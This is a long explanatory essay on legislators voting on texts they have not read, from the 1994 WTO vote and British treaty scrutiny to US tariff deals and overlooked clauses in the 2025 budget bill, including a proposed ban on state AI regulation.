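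Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi told the Senate how he had informed himself about the WTO agreement, whose final text he said was 22,000 pages long. (Nader's 540 pages presumably left out the long national lists of tariff commitments.) Cochran had met colleagues and talked to officials of the current administration and the two before it, then asked his staff to sift what he had collected and write down the facts. He had the resulting document, "GATT Agreement Facts", printed in the record for other senators to use. He had five minutes to speak, so he read out only a few of the facts, including that American exporters accounted for almost 12 per cent of world exports and that the agreement would cut tariffs on manufactured goods by more than a third.

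He also attached a list of farm organisations and companies that supported the agreement, noting that it ran to three single-spaced pages. A senator who had no time for the summary could look for growers and mills from her own state. Their support was informative because they had money at stake, and some had presumably paid lawyers to study the parts that affected them. But the list came from a coalition called Ag for GATT, so it included only supporters. To judge how farmers in general felt, she would also need to know who had declined to join or had organised against the agreement.

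At each stage the material became shorter, and somebody chose what to keep. The officials Cochran consulted had served under Reagan, Bush and Clinton, whose administrations had all negotiated the agreement. They were the best-informed people available, but they were assessing their own work. Republican and Democratic officials normally have reason to contradict each other, which makes their consensus reassuring, but here they shared an interest in seeing the agreement pass.

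### When a cue is as good as reading

A member who follows a specialist instead of reading the bill herself avoids the risk of misunderstanding it, but she takes on the risk that the specialist wants something she doesn't.

Suppose each bill is either good or bad for a legislator's district. If she reads a bill outside her own field, she judges it correctly 70 per cent of the time. A specialist colleague judges correctly 95 per cent of the time whether a bill is good for his own district, and the two districts have the same interest on nine bills out of ten. If she copies his vote, she votes correctly 95 per cent of the time when their districts' interests match and 5 per cent of the time when they differ. Overall she votes correctly 86 per cent of the time, much better than the 70 per cent she could manage by reading.

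The result depends on how often their interests match. If they match on seven bills in ten, following him gives her the right vote 68 per cent of the time, and she would do slightly better to read. The two methods do equally well when their interests match on about 72 per cent of bills. This helps to explain why members look for cues inside their own party, and why they might prefer a colleague from a similar district to a better-informed one from a different kind of district. Curry examines shared values as one of four possible grounds for trusting leaders, along with the leader's ability, the length of the relationship and how well the leader shares information.

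If she knows which bill in ten divides their districts, she can do better still by reading that one herself and following him on the rest. She will then be right about 92 or 93 per cent of the time. Some of Jones's interviewees described roughly this, reading the bills that interested them and relying on others for the remainder. The difficulty is recognising the bill she needs to read. A clause that harms her district may be in a bill on a subject that has never concerned her, and she would have to read the bill to find it.

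A cue is usually just a yes or a no, which is all a member can use under fast track. On a bill she can amend, she also needs to know which clause to change and what to put in its place. Jones gives an example from the health care law of 2010. Republicans fought the bill partly by attacking its length and complexity, and many of them later said they supported some of its main provisions. Rick Berg, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in 2012, listed five such provisions, including coverage for children up to the age of 26, and reckoned that they came to ten pages out of 2,700. A party cue to reject the whole bill may have been right for members who disliked the other pages, but it didn't help them bargain over the provisions they supported.

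### How many readers a legislature needs

A member can safely follow other members' votes only if enough of them have read the bill. Suppose a bill contains one harmful clause, and each ordinary reader, working independently, has a 5 per cent chance of noticing it. As more members read the bill, the chance that at least one notices the clause rises quickly at first and then levels off.

| Independent readers | Chance that at least one notices the clause |
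|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

In the US House, then, the clause would be about as likely to be noticed if 100 members read the bill as if all 435 did. A few specialists can also replace many ordinary readers. If each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the clause, at least one of three will find it about 66 per cent of the time, which is slightly better than 20 ordinary readers. On these assumptions, having every member read every bill, as people commonly demand, would take far more reading than necessary. A legislature could get most of the protection from a few dozen careful readers, many of whom need not be members.

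The assumption that members read independently is much harder to meet. If 20 members study the same summary and it leaves out the clause, none of them will find it, and the table's 64 per cent falls to zero. Similarly, a hundred members who follow one committee chair count as one reader. The summary's author may also have left the clause out on purpose. Leaders who want a bill to pass have little incentive to advertise its weakest provisions, and Curry found that members depend heavily on leaders and committee chairs for information, because leaders and chairs have the staff to produce it.

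A reader who finds a clause must also tell somebody, be believed, and have time to act. Outside readers can be good at telling somebody. Before the 1994 vote, constituents complained to Domenici that the trade agreement would require every American to receive an identification number at birth. He explained to the Senate that the requirement was in the implementing bill, not the agreement, and that it concerned Social Security numbers. It was meant to stop people from claiming tax deductions for children who did not exist, which would help replace the lost tariff revenue. But because the bill was under fast track, a senator who agreed with the complaint could do no more on the floor than vote against the whole package.

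A Westminster journalist told Jones that if a bill becomes politically contentious, MPs who didn't know or care about it "would suddenly start to know or care about it". Cue-taking therefore works best on subjects with organised, watchful groups on both sides. Many people with money at stake read the farm provisions of a trade agreement, but a clause that costs a very large number of people a small amount each, or affects people who have no organisation, may have no such readers.

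### Voting on promises

Cues can also come from outside the text. In the week before the 1994 vote, Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, and the Clinton administration agreed to support a law the following year creating a commission of five federal appeals judges to review WTO rulings against the United States. If the commission found three rulings unfair within five years, any member of Congress could introduce a resolution to withdraw from the WTO, with a guaranteed quick procedure.

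Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, told the Senate that this improvement helped persuade her that joining the WTO would not harm American sovereignty. She also relied on Robert Bork, a former judge and prominent conservative legal scholar, who had called the sovereignty objection a "scarecrow". Chuck Grassley of Iowa listed Dole's commission among the country's safeguards. Yet Congress would have to create the commission in a later session, and senators who had read every word of the agreement and the implementing bill would have found nothing about it. Hollings complained that Dole had got his amendments at the White House, and said he did not know what they were.

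Hutchison and Grassley may have had good reason to trust Dole, who was about to become majority leader and could be expected to bring the promised bill to the floor. But while members can check a leader's summary against the text, Hutchison and Grassley could not check Dole's promise until they saw what the next Congress did, when their votes on the WTO would already be final.

### Influence or agreement?

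Members of a party vote alike most of the time, but the voting record does not show whether they copied each other or reached the same conclusion separately. They may have joined the same party because they already held the same opinions, and they may face the same pressures from voters, donors and whips.

Interviews help because members can describe what they do, but they are less reliable on whether it affected the members' votes. Members who say they relied on a colleague's advice may have sought out advice they already agreed with, or they may say they made up their own minds because they have forgotten the conversation that settled it. Floor speeches are even worse evidence. Cochran used his five minutes to give the reasons he wanted to give in public, and Hollings quoted Brown because Brown was useful to him.

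Legislators who vote alike may be influencing each other or may already agree, and researchers can use chance to distinguish the two. If a legislature seats its members by lot or in alphabetical order, neighbours have not chosen each other, so any extra agreement between them probably comes from sitting together. A researcher could also brief a randomly chosen group of members on a bill, then compare the votes of their office neighbours or close colleagues with those of members whose neighbours received no briefing. These designs can show that cues move votes, and by how much on average. But if whips have already settled most votes, the average effect of a colleague will look small even if members follow colleagues closely on the few votes that are open. An effect measured on minor bills in one chamber might also be quite different on a major trade agreement.

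None of this would show whether the members who followed a cue voted well. To judge that, a researcher would have to know how they would have voted if they had read and understood the text. The researcher could give some members the full text and an expert to explain it, give others only the party's briefing, and test both groups on the contents before they voted, much as Nader proposed. If both groups voted the same way, the briefing would have served as well as reading, at least on that bill. A difference would mean that the briefing had left out something members would have cared about, and the test answers might show what.

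Curry doubts that existing sources of information serve members well. In LegBranch's *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*, he writes that because members turn to their leaders for the expertise they lack, debate on many bills is full of "partisan talking points". Lee Drutman, who reviewed Curry's book, thinks that a better-informed House would probably be less polarised, and that ordinary members now drift between "learned helplessness and angry rebellion". Curry wants to give members more expert help of their own. By the arithmetic above, that would do more good than making each member read the bills, provided that the new experts worked from the text and not from the leadership's summary.

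## Treaties and trade deals that parliaments barely examine

Many international agreements never come to a vote in the legislature, unlike the bills that members pass unread on a colleague's advice. The British Parliament approves most treaties by not objecting to them, and since fast track lapsed in 2021, American presidents have made trade deals without sending them to Congress.

### Twenty-one sitting days

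The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 (CRaG) sets the British procedure for ratifying treaties. It wrote into law a convention that Arthur Ponsonby, a Foreign Office minister, announced in 1924. The government lays a treaty before both Houses and must then wait 21 days on which both are sitting. Ministers can override an objection from the Lords by publishing their reasons, but doing so after an objection from the Commons starts another 21-day period, according to UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. The Commons can then object again, so in theory it could hold up a treaty indefinitely.

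Goldsmith points out that the Commons has never used this power. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and tends to refuse time for treaty debates, and without a debate the Commons cannot pass a resolution that counts. When the Lords debated his committee's report on the subject in March 2026, Goldsmith called the power "more theoretical than real", according to Hansard.

Ponsonby, then a minister, promised MPs in 1924 that if the opposition or any other party formally asked to discuss a treaty, "time will be found". In January 2010 the Europe minister, Chris Bryant, gave MPs a similar assurance and said the Commons "would always have the right of veto, should it choose to implement it". Lord Callanan, a Conservative, quoted both men in the 2026 debate because the Labour government had refused his party a Commons debate on the treaty with Mauritius over the Chagos Archipelago.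 Baroness Chapman, the minister who replied, said she did not know why the government had refused.

Critics also attacked the Conservative government for not giving the Commons time to debate the Rwanda treaty when the Lords voted against it in January 2024. Ministers answered that MPs had already had a chance to discuss it during debates on the related bill, according to ConservativeHome's *Parliament should play a more active role* (2024). A government with a working majority would probably win most votes on treaties, so refusing to hold them mainly spares its own MPs from taking a recorded position.

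The 21 days also leave little time to study a difficult treaty. Goldsmith's committee has to take evidence and publish a report early enough for the Lords to debate it before the period ends. It had just over three weeks for the Chagos treaty. The government turned down a request for more time, although it accepted that public interest was high and that ratification was not urgent. It did extend the period for the 100-year partnership treaty with Ukraine to allow a debate. For free trade agreements, ministers send Parliament the text after signing but before the 21 days begin, which usually gives the committee three or four months.

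The committee's 2025 report proposed that the government grant one extension of up to 21 days if the committee gave reasons, unless the government had compelling operational reasons to refuse. The government replied that it needed the flexibility to refuse, and Goldsmith complained that it had not directly addressed the proposal. In the debate, Chapman agreed to consider the proposal. She also promised earlier notice of forthcoming treaties and a better template for their explanatory memorandums.

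Chapman defended the existing law by comparing Britain with similar parliamentary systems. Canada's parliament gets as long as Britain's to examine treaties, she said, and those of Australia and New Zealand get less. She also argued that a compulsory vote would make it harder for ministers to negotiate. Her comparison addresses time, but the committee complained mainly about Parliament's lack of power. Witnesses told the committee that Parliament neglects treaties partly because it can do so little about them. If they were right, a longer period alone would not help much, since members would have no better way to act on the problems they found.

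A Commons committee called in January 2024 for a vote on every treaty before ratification. That would probably produce many perfunctory votes, because most treaties are routine or technical. Under a more selective plan from the British research centre CITP, a committee in each House would identify the important treaties, and the Commons would vote on whether to consent to them. Parliament would also be involved in free trade agreements from the negotiating mandate onwards. This plan would concentrate members' attention on a small number of texts, but its success would depend largely on whether the committees could recognise an important treaty that looked routine.

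### Agreements outside the procedure

CRaG applies to treaties that need ratification. A minister who wants to avoid it can sometimes use a memorandum of understanding or another non-binding instrument, which records two governments' intentions without creating legal obligations. Goldsmith told the Lords that the Home Office often uses such arrangements to get other countries to take migrants whom Britain expels. The first version of the Rwanda scheme was one such arrangement. Amendments to a treaty can also escape the procedure, even if Parliament had the chance to examine the original.

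Lord Johnson of Lainston, who succeeded Goldsmith as chair, asked how many non-binding agreements existed. Chapman, who had been a Foreign Office minister for almost two years, replied, "I do not even know how many I have signed". She described them as uncontentious statements about matters like shared values and protecting the rainforest, and said that counting them might take too long.

This may well be true of most of them, but the procedure also missed Britain's 2025 understanding with the United States on tariffs, which affected whole industries. Without a list, neither Parliament nor, apparently, the minister can tell how many of the others matter. Another peer complained that successive governments had rejected proposals for a central register.

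### The EU–UK agreement of December 2020

Britain's trade agreement with the European Union is the largest recent treaty that the British Parliament handled in a hurry. The dates below come from Fowler (2020) in *Parliament's role in scrutinising the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement*, Grogan (2020), and Wahl (2021) in *Brexit*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2020 | Negotiators reach agreement |
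| 26 December | Treaty becomes public |
| 29 December | British government publishes the implementing bill |
| 30 December | Both Houses consider and pass the bill |
| 1 January 2021 | Treaty begins to apply provisionally |
| 27 April | European Parliament votes to consent |
| 30 April | Period of provisional application ends |

The treaty had 1,246 pages, 410 of main text and 836 of annexes and protocols, according to *Brexit got done (Pt 2)* (Zander, 2021). At 30 pages an hour, a member could have read the main text in about 14 hours and the whole treaty in about 42. A determined member could have read the main text over the Christmas holiday, but few could have read all of the treaty, and no select committee had time to examine it properly.

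Members voted on an 80-page bill to give effect to the treaty, not on the treaty itself, and had seen the bill for less than a day. The Commons spent under five hours on it and the Lords just over eight. Neither House had a committee stage or could consider amendments. The Commons limited speeches to four minutes and later to three, and the Lords limited them to three throughout. Grogan notes that the bill also set aside the 21-day requirement.

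MPs had rejected a better procedure in January 2020, when they voted 347 to 251 against a cross-party amendment that would have required the Commons to approve the future treaty and given select committees time to report on it. Robin Walker, the minister who opposed it, argued that such conditions could delay the talks and make it "very challenging indeed" to finish by the end of the year. He was right that time would be short, but ministers had chosen the timetable, and they had until the end of June to ask for a longer transition period. The Commons debated an extension only in July, after that deadline had passed, on a motion from the Scottish National Party. The government decides when opposition parties get their debating days.

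By 30 December, rejecting the treaty would have meant Britain leaving the single market and customs union less than 48 hours later with nothing to replace them. As in the agenda-setter model, members facing that alternative had reason to accept almost any agreement, whether or not they had read it. Many who voted yes may have been making a reasonable choice. They had lost their influence over the text months earlier, when they left the government free to present it so late.

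More time did not always help MPs with earlier treaties. They had the Withdrawal Agreement, which set the terms of Britain's departure from the EU, for two months before they began considering the bill to implement it. The Commons then spent four days on the bill over three weeks. Fowler quotes some MPs complaining afterwards that unpleasant details had been "buried in the fine print, unnoticed by many". The Single European Act, the treaty that created the single market, passed much more slowly. The Commons began considering its bill two months after the signing, spent five days on it over three months, and finished a year before the treaty was due to take effect.

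At least one passage in the treaty suggests that its drafters had not read it closely either. The BBC's *Brexit deal mentions Netscape browser and Mozilla Mail* reports that an annex on page 921 described Netscape Communicator 4.x and Mozilla Mail as "modern" email software. The last major release of Netscape Communicator was in 1997. Several people traced the wording to a 2008 EU law.

Copying from existing law is often sensible because officials already know how to apply it, but this passage also set security standards for messages containing DNA profiles. Gizmodo's *Netscape Makes Baffling Appearance in Brexit Trade Deal* reproduces the annex's requirement that two outdated techniques, 1024-bit RSA encryption and the SHA-1 hash algorithm (a way of checking that data has not changed), "shall be applied". The Home Office replied that it used the latest technology in practice and protected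 the data properly. If so, the mistake did little harm, but officials were already relying on standards other than those in the treaty.

Outside readers found the passage within days, and the BBC reported on it before Parliament voted. The discovery made no difference, because the two governments had already settled the treaty and members could not amend the bill.

Fowler called the day's proceedings a farce, but she also points out that Parliament was fortunate to have them. It got a vote only because the government decided that the treaty required legislation. Otherwise, ministers could have declared an "exceptional case" under CRaG and signed, applied and ratified the treaty by 1 January without involving Parliament. The government took the bill to royal assent without the devolved legislatures' consent, and the Cabinet Office's *Update on the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020*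 defended this on the grounds that the circumstances were "not normal".

The House of Lords Constitution Committee wanted Parliament to review the EU Future Relationship Act after it passed, because the rushed procedure had greatly restricted scrutiny beforehand. The government thought the bill unsuitable for such a review, but the committee disagreed, according to UK Parliament's *Lords urge post-legislative scrutiny of EU Future Relationship Bill* (2020). A later review could not have changed the treaty without the EU's agreement, but it could have found faults for the two sides to correct.

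### A later vote in Brussels

The European Parliament refused to rush its examination through in the last days of December, so the EU's governments applied the treaty provisionally without waiting for it to finish. Fowler notes that this left the European Parliament worse off than Westminster in one respect, because its members voted only after the treaty had been operating for almost four months.

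Members of the European Parliament used the delay in ratifying the UK trade deal as leverage. *European parliament votes to ratify UK trade deal* (Stone, 2021) reports that they held up ratification because of concerns about how Britain was implementing its commitments. They then consented by 660 votes to 5, with 32 abstentions. Reuters' *Distrustful EU lawmakers back trade deal with Britain* describes their clear mistrust of the British government at the time of the vote.

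The lopsided result is weak evidence that members approved of each clause. The provisional period had three days left, and rejecting the treaty would have cut off trade arrangements that businesses were already using. Still, members had months to study the text. Like MPs, they could not change its wording, but they could use their consent to press Britain on how it carried out the treaty.

Goldsmith thinks the power of consent also matters during negotiations. Because the European Parliament must approve certain kinds of treaty, EU negotiators have an incentive to share information and cooperate with it. British ministers know that the Commons has never blocked a treaty, so they have much less reason to consult it.

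### American trade deals without a vote

The United States made trade agreements without a specific vote in Congress long before fast track lapsed. The Congressional Research Service calls many of them "hybrid" agreements because they seem to rest partly on the president's own powers and partly on powers Congress has given the executive. They generally deal with matters such as labelling, customs procedures or digital trade rather than tariff rates. One study counted 1,225 of them. Some were not publicly available, and researchers could find others only through subscription services.

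Their use has grown especially since the 1990s, so the lapse of fast track in 2021 cannot fully explain the growth. In 2019, the first Trump administration used the 2015 act, which was still in force, to cut tariffs in one agreement with Japan. It made a separate agreement with Japan on digital trade without naming any legal authority. Some House members asked what the authority was, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish from public sources whether they got a formal answer.

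Supporters of such agreements offer three legal arguments. The first is that Congress gave the Trade Representative the power to make them by putting that official in charge of trade policy and negotiations. But the statute does not expressly include a power to conclude agreements, and Congress set out fast track in detail in the same legislation, which would have been odd if the Trade Representative could make agreements without it.

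Another argument is that an agreement needs no new approval if existing law already lets the executive carry it out. The Obama administration made this case for an anti-counterfeiting agreement signed in 2011. Some members of Congress replied that having a power is different from promising another country to use it in a particular way. If Congress later changed the law, it could put the United States in breach of a promise Congress had never approved.

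The last argument is that Congress has accepted the practice by leaving it alone for so long. This argument is weak for any agreement Congress did not know about, and some of the texts were hard to find for the study, which suggests there were several such agreements. A disclosure law that took effect in September 2023 may make it easier to tell which agreements Congress knows about.

A trade agreement that Congress never voted on can change how its laws apply. In 2022 Congress limited certain tax credits for electric cars based on where the minerals in their batteries came from. Minerals qualified if companies extracted or processed them in the United States or in a country that had a "free trade agreement" with it, a term the law left undefined. In March 2023 the administration signed an agreement with Japan on critical minerals. It did not cut tariffs and never went to Congress, but the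 Treasury treated it as a free trade agreement, so minerals from Japan qualified. Members introduced bills to reserve the term for broad agreements that Congress had approved. Congress later ended the credits for cars bought after September 2025.

Congress reacted more firmly to an agreement with Taiwan. The executive signed it in June 2023 without asking for approval, and Congress then passed an act approving it. In the act, Congress declared that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress". Any further agreement under the same initiative would need its own act of approval and would have to be posted online for at least 60 days before the president entered into it. Committees would also see American proposals before Taiwan did. Joe Biden signed the act but said he would disregard the rules on sharing proposals where they interfered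 with his power to negotiate. He did not object to the rule requiring a vote.

### The tariff deals of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump raised tariffs on most imports in 2025, then offered to lower some of them in deals with individual countries. The United States and Britain announced their deal on 8 May. Its main text included a quota of 100,000 British vehicles a year at a tariff of 10 per cent and mutual concessions on beef, but stated that it was not legally binding. Trump put parts of it into effect by executive order the following month.

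Neither legislature had to approve the deal, because Trump was adjusting tariffs he had imposed himself and the British government had no treaty to lay before Parliament. The deal with the European Union, announced in July 2025, set a general ceiling of 15 per cent on American tariffs and was also non-binding. But the EU needed legislation to make its own tariff cuts, so its lawmakers, unlike Congress, had a formal part in carrying out the deal.

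The president's lawyers have a precedent for non-binding deals. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld arrangements in which foreign steel producers promised to limit their exports to the United States, partly because nobody could enforce the promises in court. A dissenting judge thought the non-binding label misleading, because trade agreements often depend on good faith and governments still intend to keep them. The dissent seems right about the practical effect of the 2025 deals. A carmaker cares whether the tariff is 10 per cent, and the legal status of the deal matters mainly if somebody breaks it.

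On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use a 1977 emergency powers law to impose his sweeping tariffs. Some of the tariffs that other governments had bargained to reduce therefore had no legal basis. Trump immediately announced a global tariff of 10 per cent under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, then raised it to the maximum of 15 per cent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem* (2026). Those tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, which seemed likely to force the vote that the deals had avoided.

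But the ruling left the president other statutes for imposing tariffs. The Congressional Research Service reports that by late September, the administration's tariffs under Section 301 of the same act covered most imports. That section lets the Trade Representative investigate foreign trade practices and impose tariffs in response, without a vote in Congress.

### A rushed vote or none

When presidents stopped using fast track, Congress lost its vote on their trade deals, and presidents had little reason to give the notices or publish the drafts that the 2015 act required. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026) found that Congress had so far had no formal role in negotiating or approving the tariff deals. A Senate committee had complained that the administration would not even disclose which countries had asked for talks. Jamieson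 Greer, the Trade Representative, answered such complaints by pointing to his consultations with congressional offices.

Informing Congress is also easier than winning its approval. Before the 2026 review of the USMCA, the law required Greer to report to the revenue committees. He did so in closed meetings in December 2025 and maintained that these were enough. Some members wanted a written report, which others could have checked.

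The strongest reason to prefer even a badly informed vote to none is that it helps voters hold politicians to account. Westminster's vote on the EU trade deal in December 2020 did almost nothing to check the treaty's details, but ministers had to defend the agreement in public, and voters can look up how their MPs voted. British voters have no such record for the 2025 tariff deal with the United States.

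A non-binding deal does have the advantage of being easier to abandon if it turns out badly, while a hurried vote can give a text legal force before anyone has found its faults. A vote would add little to a modest agreement to cooperate on research. These arguments are weaker for tariff deals, because companies base investments on them and other governments change their own laws in return.

Reformers also have to allow for governments changing the form of an agreement to avoid a vote. In *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026*, a summary of his bill, Wyden (2026) proposes requiring congressional approval for all binding trade agreements. That requirement alone would not have covered the deals with Britain and the EU, which were non-binding. The bill's requirement that Congress approve new tariffs would do more, because it covers Section 301. The bill would also remove the tariff powers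 in Sections 122 and 338. A president would then have much less to trade away without asking Congress.

The bill would also create a joint committee, with its own nonpartisan economists and lawyers, to examine the president's tariff proposals and recommend whether Congress should vote on them within a short period. Members would get some of the independent expertise they now lack, but they would also face another short deadline.

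## Clauses and errors discovered after the vote

Legislators who approve a long text on trust sometimes find out within days that it contains something they oppose. Their chance of fixing it depends largely on whether another chamber still has to vote and can change the wording. Congress passed bills in both situations in 2025.

### The AI clause in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put most of President Trump's domestic programme into the 1,037-page One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended tax cuts, raised spending on defence and immigration enforcement, and reversed climate measures from the Biden years. Fox News reported that pages 278 and 279 would bar states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" artificial intelligence models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Laws that made AI easier to buy and use were exempt.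 Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, put the section at 450 words, which would take a little over two minutes to read. State lawmakers filed more than 1,000 bills on AI that year, so the ban would have blocked a great deal of state regulation.

The sponsors proposed the clause openly. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced it in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which he chaired, and the committee approved it on 14 May by 30 votes to 24. On 16 May, The Markup (2025), a technology news site, covered the clause, and an association of state securities regulators wrote to Congress to oppose it. On 21 May, a House subcommittee held a hearing that centred on the clause, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

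House leaders finished the final version of the bill at 10:40 that evening, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). Members had about eight hours before they passed it by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes, but on 3 June she wrote on X that she had not known about the AI section and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there".

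One of Greene's two explanations was that it is hard to read more than 1,000 pages "when things keep changing up to the last minute". That was true of the bill, but it does little to explain why she missed this clause, which the committee had approved eight days before the vote. Three more days with the final text might not have helped her.

Her other explanation, which she gave Fox News, was that she should have been "able to trust Republicans" not to destroy federalism. This fits better with how members decide their votes. She followed her party's cue, assuming it shared her view of states' rights, and on this clause it did not. Democrats had objected to the clause repeatedly, and Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania had raised it in the debate. But they objected to most of the bill, so their complaints did little to help her find the one clause she would also oppose.

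### Three votes from Nebraska

Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, had made a similar admission a week earlier, as 3 News Now's *Congressman Mike Flood tells crowd he didn't read portions* reports. At his town hall on 27 May, a constituent, Colleen Nygern, asked the first question, about section 70302, more than 500 pages into the bill.

The section barred courts from spending federal money to enforce a contempt citation against anyone who disobeyed an injunction or temporary restraining order, unless the court had required *security* when it issued the order. Security is money that the side asking for an order puts up in case the order turns out to be wrong. The section also covered orders that courts had already issued. Flood said the provision "was unknown to me when I voted for that bill", and the crowd booed. He said he would have voted no if he had realised what it did. A House committee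 had approved the provision three weeks before the vote.

Greene would have understood the AI clause if she had read it, but Flood might have read section 70302 and still missed its importance. The section doesn't mention the president or his officials. To see that it might let them ignore judges, a reader has to know that courts issue many orders against the government without requiring security.

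The television station asked Nebraska's other two House members about the section. Don Bacon said he had known about it and was "totally fine" if the Senate took it out. He had voted yes because he cared more about taxes, defence, energy and the border. Adrian Smith supported the section. All three men voted yes, and the official record does not show which of them had not heard of the section, which did not mind losing it and which wanted it.

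Bacon's answer also shows that reading the bill would not have changed every vote. He knew what the clause said and would have been glad to see it removed, but he voted for the bill in the hope that the Senate would improve it.

### Was Greene's vote decisive?

Greene's vote was decisive on the official count. House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) lists 215 Republicans in favour, two Republicans and 212 Democrats against, and one Republican voting "present". If Greene had voted no, the bill would have lost 214 to 215. If she had voted "present", the vote would have tied, and a tie defeats a bill in the House.

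But the official count understates the support for the bill. Andrew Garbarino and David Schweikert, both Republicans, missed the vote by accident, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn't vote for Trump's 'big, beautiful bill'* (2025). Speaker Mike Johnson said that Garbarino had fallen asleep and joked that the result should have been 217 to 214. Andy Harris, who voted "present", said he did so to move the bill along, so he might have voted yes if leaders had needed him. The table shows how the result changes under these assumptions.

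| Assumption | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 215 | 214 | Passes |
| Greene votes no | 214 | 215 | Fails |
| Greene votes no, both absent Republicans vote yes | 216 | 215 | Passes |
| Greene and Flood vote no, both absent Republicans vote yes | 215 | 216 | Fails |
| The same, and Harris votes yes | 216 | 216 | Fails |

With everyone present, Greene alone could not have stopped the bill, but she and Flood together could have, if nobody else had changed their vote. Leaders would probably have changed the text first. They were already bargaining with several groups of Republicans who threatened to withhold their votes, and dropping 450 words on AI would have been a small concession. Because Greene did not know about the AI clause, she lost the chance to bargain over it on the night when a single vote had the most influence.

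### How the Senate removed the clause

Senators doubted from the start that the clause could survive in their chamber. Republicans were using *reconciliation*, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without a filibuster. The *Byrd rule* excludes provisions that are not about the budget from such bills, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws looked like one of these. On 5 June, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the clause so that states that kept regulating AI would lose money from the $42 billion federal broadband programme.

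State officials campaigned against both versions. The opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement from the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, and then abandoned the agreement, according to Axios (2025). Early on 1 July she offered an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

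The clause had plenty of support a few weeks before the vote. All 100 senators voted, so Cruz, who had described it to NOTUS, a political news site, as "a terrific policy", must have voted to remove it. Mike Rounds and Bernie Moreno, who had also defended it, must have done the same. The supporters seem to have given up when Blackburn's compromise collapsed. If she had kept to it, some version of the clause might well have become law.

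Greene's admission probably had little effect on the outcome. Others had opposed the clause before she noticed it, and Cruz told NOTUS that her opposition did not much worry him. She had promised to vote against the final bill if the clause was still in it, which was a serious threat while the margin was one vote. But the House passed the amended bill 218 to 214, according to the Clerk of the House, and a single switched vote would not have changed the result.

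Senate Republicans wrote a provision similar to the contempt clause, restricting judges' power to issue early orders against the government. By 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, had found that it broke the Byrd rule and so would need 60 votes to stay in the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *GOP Bid to Limit Judicial Power Rejected by Senate Referee* (2025). The Byrd rule does not test whether members know what they are voting for, and it would not have caught an equally obscure clause that raised or spent money.

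### The same clause under fast track

Reconciliation and fast track both protect a bill from a filibuster, but reconciliation allows amendments. Senators offered so many amendments to this bill that reporters called the session a "vote-a-rama", the Senate's nickname for such sessions.

If the Senate had received the same bill under fast-track rules, Blackburn could only have voted for or against the AI clause and the tax cuts together. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it. Several Republicans in Congress had said they would vote no if the clause stayed, according to MeriTalk. Probably few senators would have carried out such a threat against the president's main bill. Greene would not have had a second vote either, because the bill would not have gone back to the House.

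Such a clause would be less likely to appear in a trade bill, which may contain little beyond what the agreement requires. The longer timetable also makes discoveries like Greene's, which came 12 days after the vote, less likely, but the ban on amendments makes the problems they reveal much harder to fix.

### A clause the House knew about

In November 2025 the Senate sent the House a bill to end a 43-day government shutdown, and the House chose to pass it without amendment. The bill also let senators, but not House members, sue the government if investigators obtained their phone records or other data without telling them. This provision applied retroactively to 2022. The FBI had obtained the records of several Republican senators in Arctic Frost, an investigation of attempts to overturn the 2020 election.

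John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, had added the clause with the approval of his Democratic counterpart, Chuck Schumer, according to Fox News' *House jams Senate by attaching repeal of Jack Smith provision*. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told NOTUS that somebody had "airdropped" it at the last minute and that his side had not known of it. Austin Scott, a Georgia Republican, said no committee in either chamber had examined it.

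House members knew about the clause by the time they voted. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2025), Representative Morelle, a New York Democrat, recalled that his party had asked the Rules Committee to allow a vote on removing the clause. The committee's Republicans had refused, and all but two House Republicans had then voted for the bill. Morelle accused them of pretending afterwards that they had not meant it. Scott, who had objected to the clause in the Rules Committee, replied that members had to choose between reopening the government and keeping it closed. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown, so most Republicans accepted a clause they thought indefensible.

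The bill became law on 12 November, as U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) records. A week later the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause, according to Axios' *House votes to repeal Senate's $500k perk for seized phone records* (2025). The one-sentence repeal bill also needed the Senate's approval, and some senators stood to collect money under the clause. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said he would use it to sue the Justice Department and the phone company Verizon, PBS reported, and he blocked several attempts at repeal on the Senate floor.

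Members and journalists disagreed about how much money was at stake. Axios described a right to sue for up to $500,000. Representative Steil of Wisconsin, who led the debate for the Republicans, told the House that $500,000 was the minimum for each time investigators retrieved data. Scott said the sum applied "per account, per occurrence", and that one senator expected tens of millions of dollars.

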